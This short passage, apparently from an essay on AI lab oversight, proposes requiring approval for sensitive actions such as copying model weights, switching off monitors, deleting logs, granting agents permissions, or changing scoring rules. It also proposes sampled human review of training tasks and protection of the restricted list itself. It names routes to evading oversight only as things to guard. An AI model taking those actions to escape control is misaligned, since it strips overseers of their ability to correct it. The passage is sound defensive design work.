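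A short list of restricted actions could include copying weights, changing a live model or its prompt, switching off a monitor, deleting logs and giving an agent new permissions. Researchers could still run experiments on small models, read most results and write code without waiting for anyone. Developers produce too many training tasks for a person to check each one, so they can run automated checks on all of them, have people review a random sample, and require a second approval for any change to the scoring rules for a model they plan to release. Changes to the list should also be restricted, since anyone who can remove an action from it no longer needs approval for that action.
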